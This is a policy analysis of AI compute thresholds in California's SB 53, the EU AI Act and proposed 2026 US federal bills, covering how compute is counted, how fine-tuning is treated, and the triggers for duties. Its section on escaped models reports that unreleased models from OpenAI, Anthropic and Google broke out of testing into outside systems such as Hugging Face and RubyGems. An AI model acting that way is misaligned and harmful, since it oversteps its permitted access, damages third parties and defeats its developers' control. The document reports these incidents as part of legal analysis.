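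This growth may eventually push totals back above the threshold. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI limited GPT-5's training compute mainly because it lacked the time, training data and spare chips to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. It expected GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, to use more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, the threshold missed GPT-5 partly for temporary reasons. But any company that cannot afford 10^26 operations, or prefers to use fewer, can still use the same methods.

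SB 53 was not yet law when GPT-5 came out. Suppose it had been, and that GPT-4.5 was above the threshold and GPT-5 below it. OpenAI would have been a large frontier developer because of GPT-4.5 and would have needed a framework. It would not have needed a transparency report for GPT-5, the better model, because that duty applies to each frontier model separately. The law encourages developers to report safety incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

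### Ability that arrives after training

A developer or user can also make a model more capable without adding to its training computation, by using more computation on each question. If a model solves a programming problem in 5 percent of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. This method works when someone can recognize the right answer, for instance by running the program.

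None of the main compute rules that *Beyond Training* examined counts inference, and neither do the three states' definitions. To show how large the gap could be, the paper describes an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list relying on more inference as one of four ways to build a very capable model below a training threshold. The other three are adjusting a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model that has already had some training.

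Tools add to the effect. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model much more useful for coding by connecting it to a programmer's files and software. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind note that such gains come from design rather than training compute.

The gap is limited because reasoning training and repeated attempts both require a capable model to start with, which still takes a lot of pre-training. Inference also has to be paid for with every question, so a small model that needs thousands of attempts is less useful to a petty criminal than a large one that succeeds at once. That expense offers little protection against the harms SB 53 addresses, because someone planning a major cyberattack might need only one good answer and could have the money to keep trying until they get it.

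A law could not simply add inference to the training total. A developer knows its training compute before release, but inference grows with use, and much of it may run on customers' computers. A popular translation service could use more computation in a month than an expert system for biology uses in its lifetime, so a service's total would be a poor measure of danger. The amount available for each question matters more, but it can vary between customers.

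### The growing number of models above the threshold

Some leading models stay below 10^26 training operations, but Epoch AI expected the number above that threshold to grow quickly. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected investment in the largest training runs, the speed and price of chips, the number of notable models each year, and how computation is spread among them. It then calculated how many models would pass 10^26 in three scenarios.

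| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more companies | About 80 | 528 |

The projection counts only publicly known models that Epoch AI considers notable, and it counts a model and its later versions as one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, are one entry because the company built R1 by further training V3. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for each "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, so there could be more reports than models.

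There is no official count of models above the threshold. The nearest to a current figure comes from the law firm Crowell & Moring, which wrote in a July 2026 summary that only a handful exceed it. If that is right, growth has been closer to the conservative scenario than to the median. But the firm mentioned this only in passing, and developers do not have to publish the figures that would confirm it. Any public list might also omit models that companies use only internally.

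There is good reason to expect the number of models above the threshold to grow more slowly than the trend implied. Transformer quotes an Epoch AI analyst who estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would have taken at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. He did not expect another run of that size before 2027. Reasoning training also offered similar gains with much less computing power, which has let strong models stay below the threshold.

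Even the median projection would be less of a burden than it appears, because several models can belong to one company and the revenue test limits the heaviest duties to firms that can afford them. Among developers, a rise to 235 models would matter most for startups and research groups with the basic duties. They would have to write a short report for each release and run a system for reporting incidents, which is much less work than an annual audit. The rise would matter more to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has to review the incident reports.

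### The dispute over training compute

Critics and defenders mostly agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide who receives attention. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and one of the strongest critics, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk, according to *Beyond Training*. Thresholds also ignore how people use a model after training.

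Evidence from models above the threshold also supports that view. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months, or four doublings in the three years after the executive order. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have needed about 6 × 10^24 by October 2026, which is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

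Dean Ball made a different criticism in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. American law regulates banks partly by their size, and banks generally want to grow. AI companies, however, want to reduce the computation that triggers the rules, even without a legal reason to, because it costs money. Ball thought this left lawmakers with two bad choices. If they keep raising the threshold to follow the largest models, the law covers only a few companies that already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, the law eventually covers much of the industry.

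GPT-5 supports Ball's point about efficiency. His warning about coverage had not come true by mid-2026, when the threshold had apparently covered only a few models. His conclusion was milder than his essay's title. He opposed using compute to trigger regulation of models but accepted reporting requirements for the largest training runs. SB 53 mostly requires reporting and publication, so it is closer to his position than SB 1047 was. Illinois goes beyond reporting by requiring audits.

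In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended compute thresholds as a first filter. They argued that compute should identify the models that deserve scrutiny, and that other evidence should determine what precautions a developer must take. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the same year, argues that without a filter, a regulator looking for dangerous abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that plainly lack such abilities. Large companies could afford the tests, but startups could not. The number of users or a model's demonstrated impact would be a worse filter, because officials can measure them only after release.

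SB 53 fits the filter argument fairly well. Compute determines which developers the law covers, and a large developer must then set out in its framework its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and its response when a model reaches them. This second step depends on what a model can do, as Newsom wanted in 2024, although the company judges this itself.

The argument for a compute threshold depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models with the most compute. In 2024, Transformer could reasonably say that the leading language models had consistently been the largest, but GPT-5 broke that pattern within a year. A threshold that covers harmless models wastes some effort, but one that misses the best model on the market fails at its main task. Transformer foresaw this problem when o1 appeared, and suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or extending the law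 to smaller models with similar abilities. SB 53 adopted only the first suggestion, and the hypothetical model C shows why that is not enough.

In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need additional legislation. The law gives no official the power to bring such a model under its rules in the meantime.

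### California's review of the threshold

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department cannot change them itself. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, had warned in comments on the expert group's draft report that California's AI laws would probably lack any means of updating unless someone championed it. The annual recommendation partly addresses that concern, but the legislature can ignore it.

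*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. It argues that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Missed cases therefore matter more than they would under an ordinary safety law. If the definition leaves out the most capable efficient models, legislators will lack the evidence they need to decide whether to include them.

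The law requires the department to consider that developers should be able to tell early, preferably before training, whether the law applies to them, and that the test should be simple and verifiable by people other than the developer. The department must also take account of other governments' thresholds and adopt a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes.

A direct test of ability could not easily replace compute. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal government's AI standards centre develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would be closer to the harm and could cover a model like GPT-5. But a developer could not apply it before training, and an outsider could verify the result only with access to the model and agreement on the tests.

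A simpler change would be to lower the compute threshold for companies that already exceed the revenue line. The usual objection is that a lower threshold burdens startups and universities, but the revenue line already excludes them. A company with $10 billion in revenue can afford to publish a risk summary for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and many developers already publish similar documents. The change would cover some harmless models and still miss an efficient model from a small firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal starts from a similar observation, but it drops the compute test and covers companies by their spending.

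California could also improve the existing trigger without changing the threshold, by requiring companies above the revenue line to report confidentially how much compute they used to train each major model. The state would then know how many models exceed 10^26 operations and how close the others come, which no one outside the companies, including the department, can now determine.

All three states have a reason to keep the threshold at 10^26 operations. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois copied the same definitions, so that developers could follow one set of rules. The engrossed Illinois bill doesn't ask the state's emergency agency to recommend updates until January 2029. If California acts on its first review in 2027, companies will face different definitions until the other legislatures follow.

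## The EU AI Act: 10^25 operations, later modification and release on the market

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. A developer whose model crosses it can still argue that the model does not need the strictest rules, and the European Commission can apply those rules to models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Release is a second trigger, because the Act's duties on developers apply only if they place a model on the EU market. This test became controversial in the summer of 2026, when unreleased models broke out of their test environments and into other organizations' computers.

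The Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose AI models, and the threshold of 10^25 operations matters only for the second. These models can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. At the first level, the provider, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the market, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. At the second level, for models that pose "systemic risk", the provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

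These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### How the presumption works

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. It therefore treats compute as evidence of ability, whereas in California passing 10^26 operations is itself the test.

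Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a developer estimates its total compute before the main training run starts. If it expects to pass 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure and the method behind it. It can attach arguments that the model does not pose systemic risk, including forecasts of test scores if the model does not exist yet.

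The developer has the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of meeting the duties rather than grounds for exemption. The duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. They end if the Commission accepts those arguments, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

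Rebuttal becomes easier over time because a model is compared with the most advanced ones. If a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 2027, when its largest rivals are using fifty times as much, its test scores will probably be far behind theirs. The Commission has also said that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The company would still have to prepare a case and comply in the meantime.

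The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists, according to *Article 52*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy and reach, as Prighter's *Annex XIII* sets out. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model that took little compute to train could therefore come under the strictest rules because many European companies use it.

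A leading model trained with less than 10^25 operations should in principle carry the extra duties even without a designation, because it meets the test of ability. But the guidelines require notification only when a developer crosses a compute threshold, so the Commission itself would have to find the model, probably from public test scores. The Act still has an advantage over California's law, which gives officials no such power.

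The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026. No successful rebuttal is public, though one could be confidential. The threshold was unchanged in the official text as of 27 July 2026, when a package of amendments to the Act took effect.

### What counts towards 10^25

The Commission's general rule is to count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities before the model is put into use. This includes pre-training, later training and the generation of synthetic training data. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

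The guidelines exclude safety tests, failed experiments and research that only adds to the knowledge of the developer's staff. The table applies these rules to a hypothetical model.

| Work | Operations | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Later training | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including rejected examples | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Experiments that led to a better training method | 4 × 10^24 | No |
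| Safety tests | 5 × 10^23 | No |
| **Total that counts** | **1.1 × 10^25** | |

The model exceeds the threshold only because of the artificial data. The guidelines do not require developers to count the compute used to generate artificial data that is public, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. If the developer published this data, the total would fall to 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. Few companies would give competitors their training data just to avoid the duties, but the exception shows that the count can depend on choices unrelated to a model's abilities.

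Developers can estimate compute from their chips, as in the example for California's law. For many large language models, they can also multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations.

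The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission uses a much lower figure to help identify general-purpose models. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that many operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the small models it had used to set it came from academics and non-profit researchers, whom the Act was not meant to cover.

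The threshold of 10^23 operations has exceptions on both sides. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if training it took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if its training took fewer than 10^23.

### Companies that alter or imitate someone else's model

Suppose an insurer takes a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and trains it further on its own documents. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the insurer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or risk. The usual sign is that the further training took more than a third of the original compute, which here is 10^25 operations. If the insurer used 5 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the original, it has none of the duties of a model provider. It might still have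 duties under other parts of the Act for the product it builds.

That fine-tune took fifty times the compute at which a model trained from scratch normally counts as general-purpose. The Commission chose a relative threshold because further training on the same data takes about ten times the compute for a model with ten times the parameters, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for large models. But a relative threshold also allows more modification of the most powerful models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Another company could modify a model of that size with up to about 1.5 × 10^26 operations without becoming the provider, more than California's threshold for a frontier model.

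If the insurer cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, under the guidelines the cut-off is a third of the relevant general threshold. For a model with systemic risk that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the same fine-tune would make the insurer a provider, with the full set of systemic-risk duties. For other general-purpose models it is about 3.3 × 10^22. Anyone modifying one of the largest models therefore has a reason to ask for the original figure, and developers who keep it secret may expose their customers to duties they would otherwise avoid.

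| Case | Compute used | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer fine-tunes a model known to have taken 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Not a provider |
| Same fine-tune, original compute unknown and impossible to estimate | 5 × 10^24 | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Larger fine-tune of the first model | 1.2 × 10^25 | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Developer further trains its own model, which had taken 8 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Same model, now at 1.3 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission |
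| Startup trains its own smaller model on a larger one's answers | 2.5 × 10^24 in all | Provider of a general-purpose model, with no presumption of systemic risk |

In the fourth case, all of the developer's own later versions count as the same model, and their compute accumulates. This prevents a developer from splitting one large training effort into several smaller ones.

The Commission accepts that few alterations currently use more than a third of the original compute, but it expects the one-third threshold to matter more as companies spend more on later training. The more serious problem is that a change can be dangerous without using much compute. *Beyond Training* finds that fine-tuning can remove the controls built into a model, although controls on the platform that runs it can survive. Someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals to help with weapons may use far less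 than a third of the original compute. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original provider should anticipate such small changes in its own risk assessment. Putting the duty there is sensible when the original provider decides whether to release the files, but the person who made the change has no duties under these rules.

Most of the compute behind distillation, in the last row, goes uncounted. The startup must include the compute used to generate the larger model's answers if those answers are private, but not the compute used to train the larger model. If that training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the startup gains some of the larger model's abilities while reporting a twelfth as many operations. The one-third rule doesn't cover this case either, because the startup has not altered the larger model. The EU has no equivalent of the express rule on distilled models that New York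 dropped. The Act can still cover a distilled model through the test of ability or by designation, but only if the model's performance attracts the Commission's attention.

### Release on the EU market

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for it. It can supply the model through an app, a cloud service or a free download, or by copying it onto a customer's own computers. The developer can be based anywhere. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out use in the EU, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider.

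The guidelines apply a narrower test to models used only inside their developer. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in Madrid would meet this test, and one that checks every answer of a public chatbot before users see it probably would too. A model used only for research experiments probably would not, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before release.

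A model that writes much of the code for its developer's commercial products is harder to classify. The company could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, but this becomes less convincing the more they depend on it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume the Act does not apply to internal models, and notes that AI companies have described their heavy use of AI in research.

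SB 53 deals with internal use more directly, by requiring large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on unreleased models from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes the EU's market trigger as a structural gap that the American state laws partly close through these assessments and Illinois's audits.

Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release. However, the main report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is due when a company places a model on the market, and there is no separate report on internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), they have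 committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents.

### The models that escaped testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. One of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, and Google reported a similar incident with Gemini that September. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that leave the testing environment.

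Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, describes a dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service because it escaped. A Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the rules during testing, but argued that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face, which has customers there. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

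The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a break-in does not supply a model to anyone. The argument is still appealing, because the harm to Hugging Face's customers did not depend on whether OpenAI had released the model.

The Commission may have a stronger argument in its own guidelines, which treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If the research model came from the same run as a product already on sale in Europe, it would count as the same model, and the provider's duties would already apply to it. The Commission told Soares that those duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret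 the Act authoritatively.

Developers who plan to release a model already have duties while they are training it, such as notifying the Commission. But some companies may never intend to release a model, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is difficult to use against unreleased models because it is product legislation built around placing things on the market. Amending the definition would settle whether the Act covers these models more reliably than enforcement would, but it would require new legislation.

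The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers, and those with systemic-risk models received extra questions. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to send a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If that report was due, the Commission must already consider at least some testing accidents to be covered by the Act.

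The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, require changes or order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Evaluations can take place before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office was preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The cases could open that month or be delayed until January, and would probably force the Commission to explain how it interprets the market trigger.

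### How many models exceed 10^25

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that it thinks took fewer but cannot rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number of models above the threshold in late 2026 is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI inferred many of the figures from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 or less, so with a typical error, any of them could be below the threshold.

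Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26, with a median of 81. They assumed that the computation available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that the share used for training would be divided among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

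In those years, the models in each tenfold band of training computation together used about ten times as much computation as those in the band below, so each band contained about the same number of models. As the largest training runs grow, they add new bands above a fixed threshold, and the number of models it covers rises faster each year. Raising the threshold tenfold removes only one band, so the median forecast of models covered at 10^26 operations is still about half of that at 10^25.

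The forecast may be too high because its data end before developers adopted reasoning training, but its database covers only notable models, which biases the forecast downwards. Neither the forecast nor Epoch AI's list is a count of models with legal duties, because some models are never offered in the EU and others may have been on the market before the duties began. Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, indicate that most large ones do.

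The main argument for raising the figure is that 10^25 no longer identifies the most advanced models. Grok 3 took almost forty times as much compute as the six smallest models on Epoch AI's list. A threshold that covers hundreds of models could overload the AI Office and impose costly duties on developers well behind the leaders. The Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

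There is a better case for keeping the figure for now. All three hypothetical models used earlier to illustrate California's law would exceed 10^25 operations, including the two efficient ones below 10^26, so the EU would cover models like those the American states miss. As algorithms improve, models at the EU threshold also become more capable, and an ability that makes it easier to build a weapon remains dangerous even when other companies' models are much stronger.

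The Commission can also exempt harmless models without moving the threshold, because their developers can rebut the presumption. But nobody outside the Commission can tell how long a rebuttal takes or how often one succeeds. If rebuttals are slow, a small company with an unremarkable model could spend months complying with rules that should never have applied to it.

Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They expect a threshold covering models within a factor of ten of that run to include about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. This would keep the workload steady, but a developer's duties could depend on the size of its rivals' planned runs, which it usually cannot know in advance. A competitor's larger run could also take a model outside the rules without making it any safer.

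## Proposed federal laws of 2026: compute, revenue, spending or government discretion

The European Commission can change its compute threshold or apply its strictest rules to a model below it, but the American state laws fix their numbers in statute. In 2026 several members of Congress and the AI company Anthropic proposed federal laws with other combinations of tests, including spending on AI and approval before release. None had passed by early December 2026. The Trump administration relied on a voluntary review scheme and export controls, neither of which had a numerical trigger.

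Suppose a laboratory raises $6 billion from investors, spends $3 billion of it on AI over two years, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It sells nothing and uses the model only for its own research. In California it is a frontier developer with the basic duties, but because it has no revenue, it does not have to write a safety framework or report the risks of internal use to the state.

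### The June draft: a revenue floor for everyone

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish risk management frameworks. It used the states' threshold for these developers, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

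Unlike the state laws, the draft required a company to have more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer at all, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The imaginary laboratory would therefore have had no duties, not even to report that someone had stolen its model.

The sales floor would add little protection for small firms, which can rarely afford a run of 10^26 operations. A company that can afford one with less than $50 million in sales has rich investors, so the floor mainly exempts well-funded companies that have not started selling.

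The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the overridden laws could include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The laboratory might then have lost its basic duties under California law without gaining any federal ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override.

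### The FRONTIER Act: revenue and spending together

Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, called this fast for Congress. The bill had three sponsors from each party. On 23 July the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

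The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) drops the revenue floor for the basic duties. It defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. The bill therefore covers the laboratory, which would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, within 72 hours. The laboratory would also have to publish a report on the model if it made the model available to outsiders.

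The bill then adds two higher tiers, which depend on both revenue and "AI-related development expenditures" over the previous 36 months.

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion. It must publish and follow a framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department, and normally report on the risks of internal use every three months.
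- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

A developer must pass both tests to enter a tier. The laboratory has spent three times the large tier's threshold, but it stays in the lowest tier because it has no sales, and it would stay there even if it spent $30 billion. The spending test does not close the gap for companies without revenue, though it would if passing either test were enough.

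The laboratory's status could also depend on whether interest counts as gross revenue, which the bill does not define. If the laboratory keeps $3 billion on deposit at 4 percent, it earns $120 million a year in interest. Accountants would usually report that separately from a research company's revenue, so the laboratory would probably remain outside the tier, but a regulator could argue otherwise.

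The change matters more for companies that have started selling something. The table compares three developers that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Revenue and AI spending | California's SB 53 | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue; $3 billion spent in three years | Basic duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $60 million a year; $3 billion spent in three years | Basic duties | Basic duties | Large developer |
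| $700 million a year; $400 million spent in three years | Large developer | Large developer | Basic duties |

The July bill is stricter than California's law on the second company, a start-up that invests heavily before it has many customers, and more lenient on the third, an established business that has trained one large model as a sideline. That trade-off seems sensible if spending is a better sign than sales of how close a company is to the frontier. The bill also shortens the delay in California's test by measuring both sums on the first day of every month instead of once a calendar year. Once the bill had been law for a year, a company that qualified as large would have 90 days to comply.

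Spending is harder to count than revenue. The bill covers spending on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. It does not cover serving customers, so a company would have to divide the cost of a data centre that trains models at night and serves customers by day. Safety tests and protection against theft count, so a company spending just under $1 billion could cross the threshold by hiring more testers. Few companies would cut safety work to stay under it, but the bill could easily have left these costs out.

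The July text may contain a drafting error in how it treats corporate groups. Both sums count the amounts of a developer's affiliates, as in California, but the text mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it might leave out a parent that owns the developer directly.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could then raise them by regulation. The official would have to choose the figures that best cover the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. However, the official could not lower any of the thresholds, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, as GPT-5 showed.

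### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October, Politico published a third proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had privately given to members of Congress. According to the company's description, quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an AFP report, frontier developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

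The dispute over this draft involved two lines, one of which was the compute line that decides who has duties. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a line of 10^25 operations would catch start-ups. He was probably right, because a run of that size costs about $14 million at the chip price used earlier to illustrate California's law, and many start-ups can afford that. But the line would also cover the efficient kind of model that California's law misses, and the EU already uses the same line. Whether it is too low depends on what a start-up would then have to do. A short report would take little work, while regular outside evaluations could be a heavy burden. If Sacks described the reach of the draft correctly, it would also cover the laboratory with no revenue.

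According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would also limit when the government could block a model. Officials could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report such a risk. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

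Safety advocates thought this bar was too high. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it even harder to legally prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic replied that the draft contained policies it had openly supported since June.

The criticism is reasonable, but much of it also applies to the July FRONTIER Act. That bill's emergency power depends on an imminent risk too, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), federal officials could restrict a frontier model on such grounds only through this power. The FRONTIER Act does cover more kinds of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes that a model commits without human oversight. It also lets the Commerce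 Secretary issue a provisional order before completing a full finding. If an escape like the one into Hugging Face's systems caused no injuries and limited damage, it would justify an order under either text only if officials expected much worse to follow.

### Approval before release and tests before internal use

By December the sponsors of the main bills had moved towards stronger government powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so state duties would no longer disappear where a federal trigger left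 a gap.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Release is a clear event, and a release ban is easier to enforce than a rule about what happens inside a company. But the imaginary laboratory never releases anything, so it would have no reason to seek approval.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The tests would cover a lab before it starts using its own model, unless the law's definition of a covered developer excludes companies without revenue. Models would also have to meet federal safety standards, so the government rather than the company would judge whether they are safe enough. The other two bills rely on independent verification organizations, and the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal standards.

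Under the laws described so far, a developer that passes a compute threshold takes on more duties but can still train a larger model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development. Compute is one such input, so the government could cap it. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

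| Proposal | What brings its main duties or powers into play | Position of the laboratory with no revenue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
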